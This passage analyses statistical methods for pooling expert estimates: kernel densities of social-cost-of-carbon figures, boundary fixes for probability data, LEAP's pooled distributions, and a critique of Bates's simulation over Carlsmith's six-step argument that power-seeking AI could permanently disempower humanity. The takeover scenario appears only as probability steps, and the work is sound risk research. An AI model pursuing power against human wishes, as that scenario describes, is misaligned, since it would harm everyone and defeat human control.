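This statistic is zero when all groups have the same distribution, and it has (m − 1)(p − 1) degrees of freedom for m groups. Tol's printed formulas instead compare mⱼ/n with the share of a group's own area that falls in a bin. When the groups are identical, that share is 1/p, so the printed statistic would be zero only if every group had a weight of 1/p. His tables use the correct value, wⱼ/5, so the mistake seems to be only in the printed formulas.

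The usual test compares the statistic with a chi-square distribution, which assumes n independent observations that each fall in one bin. Here each kernel spreads over several bins, which blurs the differences between groups and makes the statistic too small. The statistic also depends on n. The 2022 tables reproduce the published statistics only if n is roughly 120, well below even the number of papers. With n = 5,905, the statistic for publication periods would be about 600 instead of 12.

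Tol therefore bootstrapped the test for the 2022 version. He drew estimates at random with replacement, split them into random groups and recalculated the statistic, repeating this 1,000 times. Only 1% of the random splits produce a statistic above the 1% critical value, so a real grouping that exceeds it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Discount rates, authors and periods

The change of test reversed two of Tol's three conclusions.

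| Grouping | Version | Statistic | Chi-square p-value | Bootstrapped 1% critical value | Tol's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of time preference | 2020 | 98.6 | 0.000 | – | Groups differ |
| Rate of time preference | 2022 | 50.69 | – | 4.79 | Groups differ |
| Author | 2020 | 19.2 | 0.260 | – | No difference |
| Author | 2022 | 20.42 | – | 3.67 | Groups differ |
| Publication period | 2020 | 4.14 | 0.999 | – | No difference |
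| Publication period | 2021 | 12.77 | 0.887 | – | No difference |
| Publication period | 2022 | 11.82 | 0.92 | 9.51 | Groups differ |

The result for time preference is the clearest. In the 2022 data, estimates that use a 3% rate have 71% of their probability mass in the lowest quintile and almost none in the top two, while those that use a 0% rate have 42% in the top quintile. The kernel mean does not always fall as the rate rises, since it is $420 at 1% and $663 at 2%. Those two groups of estimates come from different papers, and 452 of the 485 estimates at 2% date from 2014 or later.

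Tol's own papers contribute more to the low end of the curve than any other author's. If their contribution to the 2020 data had been spread evenly, they would have supplied 3.55 percentage points of each quintile, but they supplied 7.22 of the lowest and 0.97 of the highest. The papers of William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for climate economics, contributed nothing to the highest. Tol concluded at the time that subjective judgement had not affected the published estimates, but his later test contradicts that conclusion.

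The reversal on publication periods had the largest consequences. In *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have not changed over time*, Tol (2021) argued that the literature did not justify higher carbon prices. A year later, after adding only six papers and 114 estimates, he argued that it did. The reversal came from a change in the critical value, since the statistic had hardly moved (the text of the 2022 preprint still gives 12.77, and its summary table gives 11.82).

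The bootstrap is a better test than the chi-square comparison, but it may find significant differences too often. It shuffles individual estimates, although the 3,871 estimates from 2018 to 2021 come from 44 papers. Estimates from the same paper tend to be similar, so the real periods would differ more than random groups even if nothing had changed over time. Shuffling whole papers would probably give a higher critical value.

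The test also does not show the direction of a change, so Tol compares kernel means for 2007–2013 and 2018–2022. They rose from $33 to $146 at a 3% rate of time preference, from $195 to $1,315 at 2% and from $446 to $1,925 at 0%, but fell from $450 to $340 at 1%. *Social cost of carbon estimates have increased over time* (Tol 2023), the version published in *Nature Climate Change*, gives the figures for 3% and 0% as its main result, converted to dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. However, the preprint's bootstrapped test found a significant difference between periods at every rate except 0%. The published abstract adds that the trend is significant if sensitivity analyses get less weight and better papers get more.

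### Other syntheses and surveys

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) avoided inventing a kernel in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*. They drew ten million values from 1,823 estimates in 147 studies. For each draw, they picked a study at random, then one of its estimates, and then a value from the uncertainty range the study reported for that estimate. Only 832 of the estimates came with such a range, so the rest remained single values.

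The median was $39 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the mean $132, even without the highest and lowest 0.1% of values. The right tail appeared heavy enough to make the variance infinite but not the mean, although Anthoff and Tol could not rule out an infinite mean. If the variance is infinite, the sample standard deviation does not converge as the sample grows, and neither does any bandwidth calculated from it.

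Moore and colleagues warn that this distribution "lacks a clear interpretation", because it partly reflects which models were convenient and which questions interested researchers. They therefore surveyed the researchers who wrote the studies and received 48 complete answers. On average, these experts thought the mean of the published estimates was $60, less than half the actual figure. Their own best estimates averaged $142.

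The experts also said which model features and discount rates they preferred. Moore and colleagues trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict published estimates from these assumptions. They then gave it the assumptions the experts favoured. The resulting distribution had a median of $185 and a mean of $283, with 90% of its weight between $32 and $874.

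In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) used expert estimates instead of the models. He asked several hundred economists and climate scientists how likely climate change was to reduce world output by various amounts within 50 years, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent the extreme outcomes. He then divided the value of the losses avoided by the tonnes of emissions cut to get an average social cost of carbon.

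Pindyck illustrates the method with a hypothetical expert who assigns a 5% chance to losing a fifth of output, a 4% chance to losing half, and the other 91% to milder outcomes. The expected loss is about 5% of output, and the two extreme outcomes account for nearly 60% of it. In the real answers, too, the social cost of carbon depended largely on the extreme outcomes.

The survey implied a cost of $200 or more per tonne of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' answers implied about $300 and economists' about $170. Excluding outliers and the less confident experts lowered the estimate to between $80 and $100. Pindyck declined to name a single figure because the experts differed so widely.

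*Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) uses quantile regression on 14,152 estimates of the social cost of carbon to model how assumptions affect each part of the distribution. Raising the rate of time preference by one percentage point lowers the 5th percentile by $11 per tonne of carbon, the median by $66 and the 95th percentile by $329. Extra damage worth 1% of output at 2.5°C of warming raises the median by $20 and the 95th percentile by $122. Two sets of assumptions can therefore produce similar medians but very different risks of an extreme cost.

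### Why show the whole curve

From Moore and colleagues' full distribution, a reader can work out the mean, the median or the chance that the cost exceeds any given amount, but the mean and median aren't enough to reconstruct the distribution. Readers need the full distribution because they use the same estimates for different decisions. A project that prevents emissions at $80 per tonne of carbon dioxide looks worthwhile at the mean of $132 and wasteful at the median of $39, so an analyst who publishes only one of those figures largely decides for the reader whether the project is worthwhile.

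The curve also shows where a disagreement comes from. Someone who considers a 3% rate of time preference indefensible can remove the layer of estimates that use it and see what is left. This works because the group densities add up to the overall density, whereas group medians generally can't be combined into the overall median. The same method would work for superforecasters and AI experts, although their estimates are probabilities, so the kernels would have to be confined to the range from 0 to 1.

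Even people who know a field well need to see the distribution of its estimates. The researchers Moore and colleagues surveyed had produced estimates of the social cost of carbon themselves, yet on average they put the mean of the literature at less than half its true value. One explanation Moore and colleagues suggest is that many had not come across some of the papers in the long right tail.

The curve depends on the analyst's choices, as Tol's $509 shows, but a single number depends on similar choices and makes them harder to see. Tol's plain average of $179 uses no kernel, yet it depends on the same weights and income limit. An analyst who publishes a curve can draw the individual estimates underneath it, so readers can see how much of its shape comes from the data and how much from the smoothing.

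A government still has to choose one tax rate. The officials who set it know more than the compiler of the estimates about the costs of setting the tax too high or too low, and they can take those costs into account if they have the full distribution.

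## Building a density from probabilities between 0 and 1

Tol's method of counting uncertain votes works for estimates of AI catastrophe only if the votes stay between 0 and 1. The example below illustrates the method with the invented panel of ten, since there seems to be no published kernel density of experts' p(doom) estimates.

### Normal kernels leak past the boundaries

The panel's ten estimates have a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points, which gives a bandwidth of 18.9 points under Silverman's rule. A Normal kernel with that bandwidth, centered on the estimate of 1%, has most of its area between about −37% and 39%, and 48% of its area is below 0%. For the whole panel, 36.5% of the area is below 0% and 3.0% is above 100%, so about two fifths of the area is on impossible values.

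The mean of this curve is still 14.0%, the same as the mean of the estimates, because each symmetric kernel is centered on its own estimate. But this match depends on the curve's negative values. If the analyst cuts the curve off at 0 and 100% and rescales the rest to an area of one, the mean rises to 26.2%.

Geenens (2013) warns in *Probit transformation for kernel density estimation on the unit interval* that a kernel density estimate can stay wrong near a boundary however large the sample. This error matters here because most expert estimates of AI catastrophe are close to zero.

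### Reflection and beta kernels

A common fix is reflection, which folds the area below 0 back to the right and the area above 100% back to the left. No weight is lost, but a vote for one in a million becomes half a bell curve with a mean of 15%, and the panel's mean rises to 23.7%. Reflection also forces the curve to be flat at 0 and 100%. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) explains in *A Fast, Closed-Form Bandwidth Selector for the Beta Kernel Density Estimator* that this creates a false "shoulder" wherever the true density is steep at the boundary.

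The beta kernel, which Chen proposed in 1999, never leaves the permitted range. Let B(t; a, b) be the density of a beta distribution, which is proportional to t^(a−1) × (1 − t)^(b−1) for t between 0 and 1. Chen's simpler estimator is

f(p) = (1/n) × Σ B(xᵢ; p/h + 1, (1 − p)/h + 1)

The density at p is the average height of the beta curve that peaks at p, measured at each expert's estimate. The curve narrows as p approaches 0 or 1. With h = 0.05, its standard deviation is 10.4 percentage points at p = 50%, 7.2 points at 10% and 4.3 points at 0%.

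Hallberg Szabadváry considers the beta kernel the best estimator in theory for data between 0 and 1, but it does not give every expert's vote equal weight. The area under B is one when t varies and p stays fixed. The estimator instead fixes t and varies p, so a vote's area need not be one. Hallberg Szabadváry shows that the error in the total disappears as the bandwidth shrinks. At h = 0.05, however, the one-in-a-million vote has an area of only about 0.10, and the panel's total is about 0.63. Chen's preferred version changes the kernels near the boundaries but still gives that vote less than a third of its full weight. Rescaling the total to one would still leave the most sceptical experts counting for less than the others.

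Swapping the roles of p and xᵢ solves this. Each expert then contributes the curve B(p; xᵢ/h + 1, (1 − xᵢ)/h + 1), which peaks at the estimate and has an area of exactly one. The curve's mean is (xᵢ + h) / (1 + 2h), which is above the estimate whenever the estimate is below 50%. With h = 0.05, the mean of the panel's density is 17.2%.

Choosing h is harder than it is for a Normal kernel. Hallberg Szabadváry offers a quick formula that starts by fitting a beta distribution to the data. If the estimates have mean m and variance v, the fitted parameters are

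a = m × (m(1 − m)/v − 1) and b = (1 − m) × (m(1 − m)/v − 1)

The formula works only if both parameters are above 1.5. For AI Impacts' undated question in 2023, with a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, a is 0.25 and b is 1.3. For the Summit on Existential Security, a is only 0.97, even though nobody answered below 5%. For the panel, a is 0.07 and b is 0.43. When both parameters are this low, the average squared error that bandwidth rules are designed to minimise is infinite for the fitted distribution, so there is no best bandwidth. Hallberg Szabadváry provides a fallback formula for such cases, but it is a rule of thumb.

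### Smoothing on log-odds

On the percentage scale, any kernel wide enough to be useful merges the panel's lowest estimates, which differ mainly by ratios. The alternative is to convert the estimates to log-odds, which have no boundaries, place Normal kernels on them and convert the finished curve back to probabilities. If g is the density of the natural log-odds, then

f(p) = g(logit p) / (p(1 − p)), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

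Dividing by p(1 − p) keeps the areas equal, because a small step dp in probability is a step of dp / (p(1 − p)) in log-odds. Near zero, a tiny interval of probability therefore covers a long stretch of log-odds and must hold all the weight on that stretch. With base-10 log-odds, the divisor becomes 2.303 × p(1 − p).

With the bandwidth from Silverman's rule, the height of g for the panel is 0.186 at 1% and 0.177 at 10%, so the two values look about equally well supported. After conversion, the heights are 8.2 and 0.86, so 1% looks almost ten times as well supported as 10%, even though both curves describe the same distribution.

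The peak of the panel's density moves far more, from about 2.3% on the log-odds scale to roughly one in 8 billion on the probability scale, where its height is above one million. None of the ten experts gave an answer near one in 8 billion, and only about 0.01% of the weight lies below it. The peak comes from the lower tail of the kernel centred on one in a million, which the conversion to probabilities squeezes into a tiny interval. A second, much lower spike appears just below 100%.

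Real data can produce similar artefacts. Geenens drew 1,000 values from a uniform distribution, whose density is flat, and smoothed them after a closely related transformation (the probit, which uses the Normal curve instead of log-odds). The estimated density was reasonable in the middle but had sharp peaks and troughs near 0 and rose steeply near 1. Converting back to the original scale had greatly magnified ripples that were too small to notice on the transformed scale. To fix this, Geenens fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the density around each point, with a bandwidth that varies along the scale. In his simulations, this method did better overall than beta kernels and the other main competitors.

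An analyst should therefore show the density on both scales, with the log-odds axis labelled in ordinary percentages, and should not report the peak as the experts' "most likely" value. Percentiles are safer to report because converting between the scales doesn't change how much of the distribution lies on each side of a point. The panel's median, for example, is 1.3% on both scales.

### Choosing the bandwidth

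The panel's base-10 log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.95, and Silverman's rule gives a bandwidth of 1.31. Moving one bandwidth up or down multiplies or divides the odds by 20, so about two thirds of the weight of the 1% vote lies between 0.05% and 17%.

The kernel for an answer of 1% is symmetric in log-odds, so its median is 1%, but its mean is 9.4% because the upper half stretches much further in percentage points than the lower half. The density for the whole panel has a mean of 19.5% and 18% of its weight above 50%, although only one expert in ten gave an answer that high.

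If the least worried expert changes their answer from one in a million to one in a trillion, the mean of the raw estimates stays at 14.0%. But the standard deviation of the log-odds rises to 3.56 and the bandwidth to 2.38, which is a factor of 240 in the odds. The 1% vote now has a mean of about 21%, and the mean of the whole density rises to about 26%, even though the only expert who changed their answer became less worried.

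The next table compares the panel's mean under these methods. The 0.64 bandwidth in the table comes from the Samotsvety forecaster whose estimate varied between 0.2% and 20%. If that range covers 90% of the forecaster's uncertainty, the matching Normal curve has a standard deviation of 0.64 in base-10 log-odds.

| Method | Bandwidth | Mean of the density |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 14.0% |
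| Normal kernels on percentages, uncut | 18.9 points | 14.0% |
| Normal kernels on percentages, cut off and rescaled | 18.9 points | 26.2% |
| Normal kernels on percentages, reflected | 18.9 points | 23.7% |
| Beta curves that peak at the estimates | 0.05 | 17.2% |
| Normal kernels on log-odds, width from one forecaster's range | 0.64 | 15.6% |
| Normal kernels on log-odds, Silverman's rule | 1.31 | 19.5% |
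| Normal kernels on log-odds, lowest estimate at one in a trillion | 2.38 | 26% |

The experts' answers are the same in every row except the last. Whether the higher means are errors depends on what an expert means by "1%". Tol aligned the peak of each kernel with the estimate, but an expert who gives a probability of catastrophe is usually judging how likely it is, all things considered. That probability is already an average over the expert's doubts, so the curve for an expert who answers 1% should have a mean of 1%.

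An analyst can make each curve's mean match the expert's estimate by moving the centre of a log-odds kernel or by using a beta curve. A log-odds kernel of width 1.31 has a mean of 1% if its centre is at about 0.027%. A beta curve with parameters kx and k(1 − x) has a mean of exactly x for any k, so using these curves keeps the panel's mean at 14.0%. However, beta curves for low estimates concentrate near zero. With k = 20, half the weight of the curve for a 1% estimate lies below about 0.1%, a value the expert might not recognise as their own view. An analyst who prefers ordinary log-odds kernels can still take the mean from the raw estimates and use the curve only to show the spread.

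Silverman's rule is also a strange measure of an expert's doubt about their own estimate, because the bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows, and polling more people doesn't make any one expert surer. With ten experts, the kernels account for about a third of the variance of the log-odds density. With 1,321, the number who answered AI Impacts' undated question, they would account for only 6%.

### Zeros and round numbers

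Zero has no log-odds, and an analyst who replaces an answer of 0% with a very small number changes the entire density. If the lowest member of the panel had answered 0%, coding that answer as one in a billion would give a bandwidth of 1.8, which is a factor of 65 in the odds. Coding it as one in a quadrillion would give a bandwidth of 3.0, a factor of about 950.

It is better to leave the zeros out of the smoothing and report them separately. If z is the share of respondents who answered 0%, the full distribution is a spike of weight z at zero plus a density with weight 1 − z for everyone else. Readers can then see how many people answered 0%, and nobody has to guess what small number they had in mind. Seven respondents in the 2022 tournament would be in that spike.

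The bandwidth must still be chosen so that one very low answer above zero cannot change it much. The distance between the quartiles is a more stable measure of spread than the standard deviation. For a Normal distribution, this distance is 1.35 standard deviations, so Silverman's rule can use the distance divided by 1.35 in place of the standard deviation. The panel's bandwidth is then about 0.9, whether the lowest answer is one in a million, one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion.

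Respondents also favour round numbers, so their answers cluster at values such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. A narrow bandwidth turns each cluster into a peak, which readers may mistake for a separate school of thought. Two equal Normal kernels merge into a single peak when they are no more than two bandwidths apart. Clusters at 5% and 10% are 0.32 apart in base-10 log-odds, so they merge at a bandwidth of 0.16 or more. Clusters at 20% and 50% are 0.60 apart and need a bandwidth of at least 0.30.

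In a survey of 1,321 people whose log-odds had a standard deviation of one, Silverman's rule would give a bandwidth of 0.25. The curve could then merge the answers at 5% and 10% into one peak but show separate peaks at 20% and 50%, if few people answered 30% or 40%. Merging answers makes the curve easier to read but hides the rounding. A row of marks under the curve, with heights showing how many people gave each answer, would keep the rounding visible.

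### The panel's composition and its weights

A density also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose a panel has two groups of five. Group A answered 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 10%, with a mean of 2.1%. Group B answered 1%, 3%, 5%, 30% and 90%, with a mean of 25.8%. Each group supplies half of the panel's density, and the overall mean is 14.0%.

If the organisers had invited three times as many people like those in group A as like those in group B, the mean would have been

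0.75 × 2.1% + 0.25 × 25.8% = 8.0%

The experts' estimates have not changed. On the log-odds scale, with the bandwidth fixed at 1.31, the same change in weights lowers the share of the density above 10% from 33% to 24%.

A three-to-one ratio between groups is realistic. The 2022 tournament's figures for extinction by AI come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, so if every person were weighted equally, superforecasters would contribute 75% of the density. Weighting the two groups equally would double the AI experts' influence. Neither weighting is neutral, since the first depends on how many people of each kind the organisers recruited and the second on how the analyst divided them into groups.

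Kernel density decomposition at least makes the choice of weights explicit. Tol notes that the group densities can have any weights that add up to one, although the result then differs from the density of the original data. An analyst can therefore publish the group densities separately and let readers weight them. For example, a reader could give the superforecasters 90% if they trust a forecaster's record more than subject knowledge, or 10% if they think records on short-term questions are irrelevant to extinction.

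LEAP also reweights its panel. Its expert respondents were 22% computer scientists, 24% economists, 20% industry staff and 34% policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports expert figures that give each category 25% of the weight and also adjust for age, gender, continent, education, experience, employment at leading AI companies and ties to effective altruism (a movement that has funded much of the work on existential risk). But the question about the pace of AI progress described the panel to respondents as 40% computer scientists and only 10% economists, and a panel with that composition will decide the answer by a vote in 2030. The experts' forecasts in this survey hardly differed by field, so the choice of weights probably matters little for LEAP's results. It could matter a great deal for estimates of AI catastrophe, where medians for different groups have differed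 by a factor of eight or more.

### How LEAP pools whole distributions

The kernel widths so far were invented, because each expert gave only one number. Many LEAP questions avoid this by collecting three numbers from each respondent. For example, respondents give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for the share of US work hours that people will do with help from generative AI in 2030.

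The researchers then fit a curve to each respondent's three numbers. They use a beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, such as a percentage, and a gamma distribution if it has only one limit. They choose the parameters that bring the curve's percentiles as close as possible to the respondent's, by least squares. The pooled density is the weighted average of the individual curves, in other words a linear pool of whole distributions. It looks like a kernel density, but every respondent has a curve with its own width and shape, so there is no bandwidth to choose. A confident expert contributes a narrow curve and an unsure one a wide curve. The variance of the pool is

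Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

where wᵢ is respondent i's weight, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of that respondent's curve, and μ is the mean of the pool. The first sum is the average within-expert uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between experts. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that a similar split holds for a large family of other measures of uncertainty.

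For AI-assisted work hours, the middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own middle range is almost the same, from 9% to 28%. The pooled density combines the disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty, so its middle half is wider, from 7.3% to 34.6%. Within-expert uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance on this question.

Respondents give no estimates below their 25th or above their 75th percentile, so the beta or gamma formula determines the shape of the curve's tails. LEAP's researchers warn that the results may be less reliable there. The British government collected more extreme percentiles, including the 1st and 99th, for forecasts that Funk describes in *Combining forecasts*. Its analysts fitted a Normal curve to each forecast and averaged the curves with equal weights. Funk preferred weights based on past accuracy, but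 nobody can calculate these for forecasts of human extinction.

Some evidence suggests that asking for distributions improves forecasts. In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 530 experts' judgements on 580 quantities from their own fields and compared them with the true values. The median of the pooled distribution was more accurate than a combination of the experts' medians. This result may not carry over to AI catastrophe, where there are no true values to check against.

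Another way to combine the curves is to take their median instead of their mean. Adamczewski did this with individual distributions for the arrival of advanced AI, which earlier analysts had averaged, though he was unsure which method was best. One argument against the mean is that it can make the combined distribution too wide. If each expert's curve already reflects how wrong that expert is likely to be, adding the disagreement between experts partly counts the same uncertainty twice. If the experts are overconfident, as people often are, the extra width may be a useful correction.

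LEAP has not applied its method to AI catastrophe. In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked each expert for a single probability per scenario for each of three dates. These answers show roughly how the expert thinks the risk accumulates over time, but not how unsure the expert is of each probability.

The variance formula also applies to a yes-or-no event, but the first sum then means something else. If an expert gives the event a probability p, its variance under that estimate is p(1 − p). For AI Impacts' undated question, the total variance is 0.162 × 0.838 = 0.136, and the variance between respondents is 0.23² = 0.053. Disagreement therefore makes up 39% of the total, and the respondents' own uncertainty makes up 61%. That 61% is uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will happen, not about the right probability, so a respondent who is sure that the chance is 50%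 contributes the maximum amount.

To pool full distributions for AI catastrophe, a survey would have to ask each expert for a range around their probability. The question would need to define that range clearly, for example as the range within which respondents expect their own estimate to fall after another month of study. An expert whose quartiles were 0.3% and 3% would get a log-odds curve with a standard deviation of 0.75, a little over half the width that Silverman's rule assigned to everyone on the panel.

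A survey could also ask experts the reasons for their estimates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were, and what would happen to the economy in each case. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy concerned the effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would arrive. Asking the same two questions about catastrophe would show whether an expert who answers 0.1% and one who answers 30% disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how dangerous it will be.

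## Distributions built from uncertain steps: "Dissolving AI Risk"

An expert who gives a single probability of AI catastrophe has usually combined several judgements, such as whether anyone will build dangerous systems and whether people could stop them. An analyst can instead ask for the probability of each step and multiply them. When experts disagree about these probabilities, the products form a distribution whose mean and median can be far apart.

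The most direct claim that mean estimates of AI risk are misleading comes from a distribution of this kind. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates (2022) argued that the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI is probably below 3%, although the average estimate is much higher. Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates. The fund's central estimate was 15%. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest run by another funder, Open Philanthropy.

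### Carlsmith's six steps

Bates's model adapts an earlier argument. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems that seek power against human wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at powerful tasks, such as research or strategy, and that make plans based on a good understanding of the world (65%).
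2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in this way are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

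Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the overall probability is their product:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5.1%

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He had never been sure of the original figure. Multiplying low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate had varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

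Conditional probabilities account for links between the events only if people take the earlier steps as given, which Carlsmith warns is difficult. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses a model in which humanity survives if any of four layers of protection works. If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But two of the layers are alignment (giving AI systems safe goals) and oversight, and alignment is itself a method of oversight. Once alignment has failed, one fewer method of oversight is available, so oversight's chance of working should be below 50%. If it were 25%, the risk would be 9.4%.

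Conditioning also doesn't account for correlations between a person's errors. Someone who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all six.

### The method from the Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen signs of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Researchers usually approach this question with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. The result, N, is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Most published estimates of N (64%) are above 100, which makes the lack of evidence puzzling.

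In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) attributed the puzzle to the use of a single number for each factor. They collected published estimates of all seven factors, then repeatedly drew one estimate at random for each and multiplied them. The resulting values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below one, so on this view an empty galaxy is not very surprising.

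"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also gives a simpler example. Suppose the probability of intelligent life arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The mean number of civilisations is still 100, but the median is about nine.

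The analogy with AI is imperfect. Sandberg and colleagues wanted the probability that a count is zero, and a mean count of 100 is little help in estimating that probability. Carlsmith's product is already the probability of the event he asks about, and drawing the steps' probabilities independently leaves the product's mean unchanged.

### A survey and 5,000 simulations

Bates applied the method to a modified version of Carlsmith's chain. The Future Fund's question assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the first step was unnecessary. A new step excluded cases in which people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. Forty-two readers of online forums where people often discuss AI risk answered the survey, and 14 of them described themselves as full or marginal experts.

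| Step, assuming the ones above it | All 42 respondents | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are initially much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gains the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
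| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six averages** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Average answer to a direct question about the whole risk** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of odds. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew an answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% in the table.

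Bates explains that high and low answers do not cancel out in a product. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% does not change that. The product is large only if all six answers are high, so one low answer is enough to make it small.

The pattern was weaker in two other runs, where 35–40% of the products were below 3%. One run used only the experts' answers. The other used estimates from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report, after Bates multiplied the odds by 1.5 and assumed AGI was certain. Bates admits that this adjustment has no methodological justification.

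As a negative check, another run used copies of Carlsmith's estimates that differed from the originals by at most 1%, and the wide distribution disappeared. This confirms that the spread in the results comes from the spread in the answers. It does not show that answers from different people should be multiplied together, because when the answers are nearly identical, the product is almost the same whichever ones are used.

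### Why the median falls and the mean does not

To test the argument, suppose a chain has two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The mean for each step is 50%, and multiplying the means gives 25%. If the steps vary independently, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%.

If the steps always go together, the only products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises to 41%. If one step is high whenever the other is low, the product is always 9%. For any two uncertain quantities X and Y,

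mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how much the two steps vary together. Here it is 0 when they are independent, 0.16 when they always match and −0.16 when they are always opposite.

Drawing each step independently therefore lowers the median but leaves the mean at the product of the averages. Mixing different people's answers assumes this independence, which can greatly change the result. Suppose one respondent answers 10% at each of six steps and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers gives 64 possible chains with a mean of 2.6%, and 62 of those chains are combinations that neither person gave.

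### What mixing did to the survey answers

The effect in Bates's data is smaller but still large. The next table compares three ways of combining the answers.

| Method | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different respondents, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |

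The essay contrasts the 18.7% in the first row with the 1.6% in the last. The ordinary means for those two rows are almost identical, so allowing for uncertainty about the steps did not lower the mean. The apparent fall comes from taking the geometric mean of odds at different stages. When it is taken before multiplication, answers close to 100% pull it up. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, for example, it is 99.0%, while the ordinary mean is 83%. When it is taken after multiplication, products close to zero pull it down.

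The middle row keeps each respondent's answers together. Its mean is nearly twice that of the mixed answers, which suggests that people who gave high answers at some steps tended to give high answers at others, though a few missing answers also affect the comparison. Low answers clustered too. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%, and five of those ten gave two or more. When the same answers are mixed at random, at least 37% of the simulated chains contain an answer below 10%.

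Critics raised this problem soon after the essay appeared. The author agreed that the method is fragile when steps are correlated, but replied that most correlations in the survey were weak and mainly involved the difficulty of alignment. The author estimated that these correlations might be lowering the result by about half, which seemed tolerable to the author when estimates span orders of magnitude. But weak correlations between pairs of steps can add up over a chain of six, and here the mean fell from 17.3% to 9.65%.

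Mixing makes more sense when people disagree about each step for unrelated reasons. Disagreements about how fast stars form probably have little to do with disagreements about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues also checked two possible sources of correlation, including life spreading between planets, and found only a modest effect. With AI, a person's beliefs about the systems' future capabilities affect several steps at once.

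The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When the author followed a critic's suggestion to remove the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

### From opinions to possible worlds

Bates treats each simulated product as a possible world and concludes that we probably live in a low-risk one. But survey respondents gave single probabilities, which do not show whether they believe in such worlds. One person may think that whether catastrophe happens will depend on a chance event with even odds. Another may think that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk. Both would answer 50%, and their answers would enter the simulation as the same number.

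If the products represent possible worlds, the 1.6% cannot be the overall probability of catastrophe, because the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points on their own. The half of worlds with a risk below 3% contribute at most about 1.5 points to the mean of 9.65%.

One critic argued that this mean was the figure that mattered for the contest, and that it was too high to count as a major change to the fund's estimate. The author only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds and thought either summary was defensible. The author's main point was that funders should plan separately for low-risk and high-risk worlds and try to find out which one they are in.

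### The number and direction of the steps

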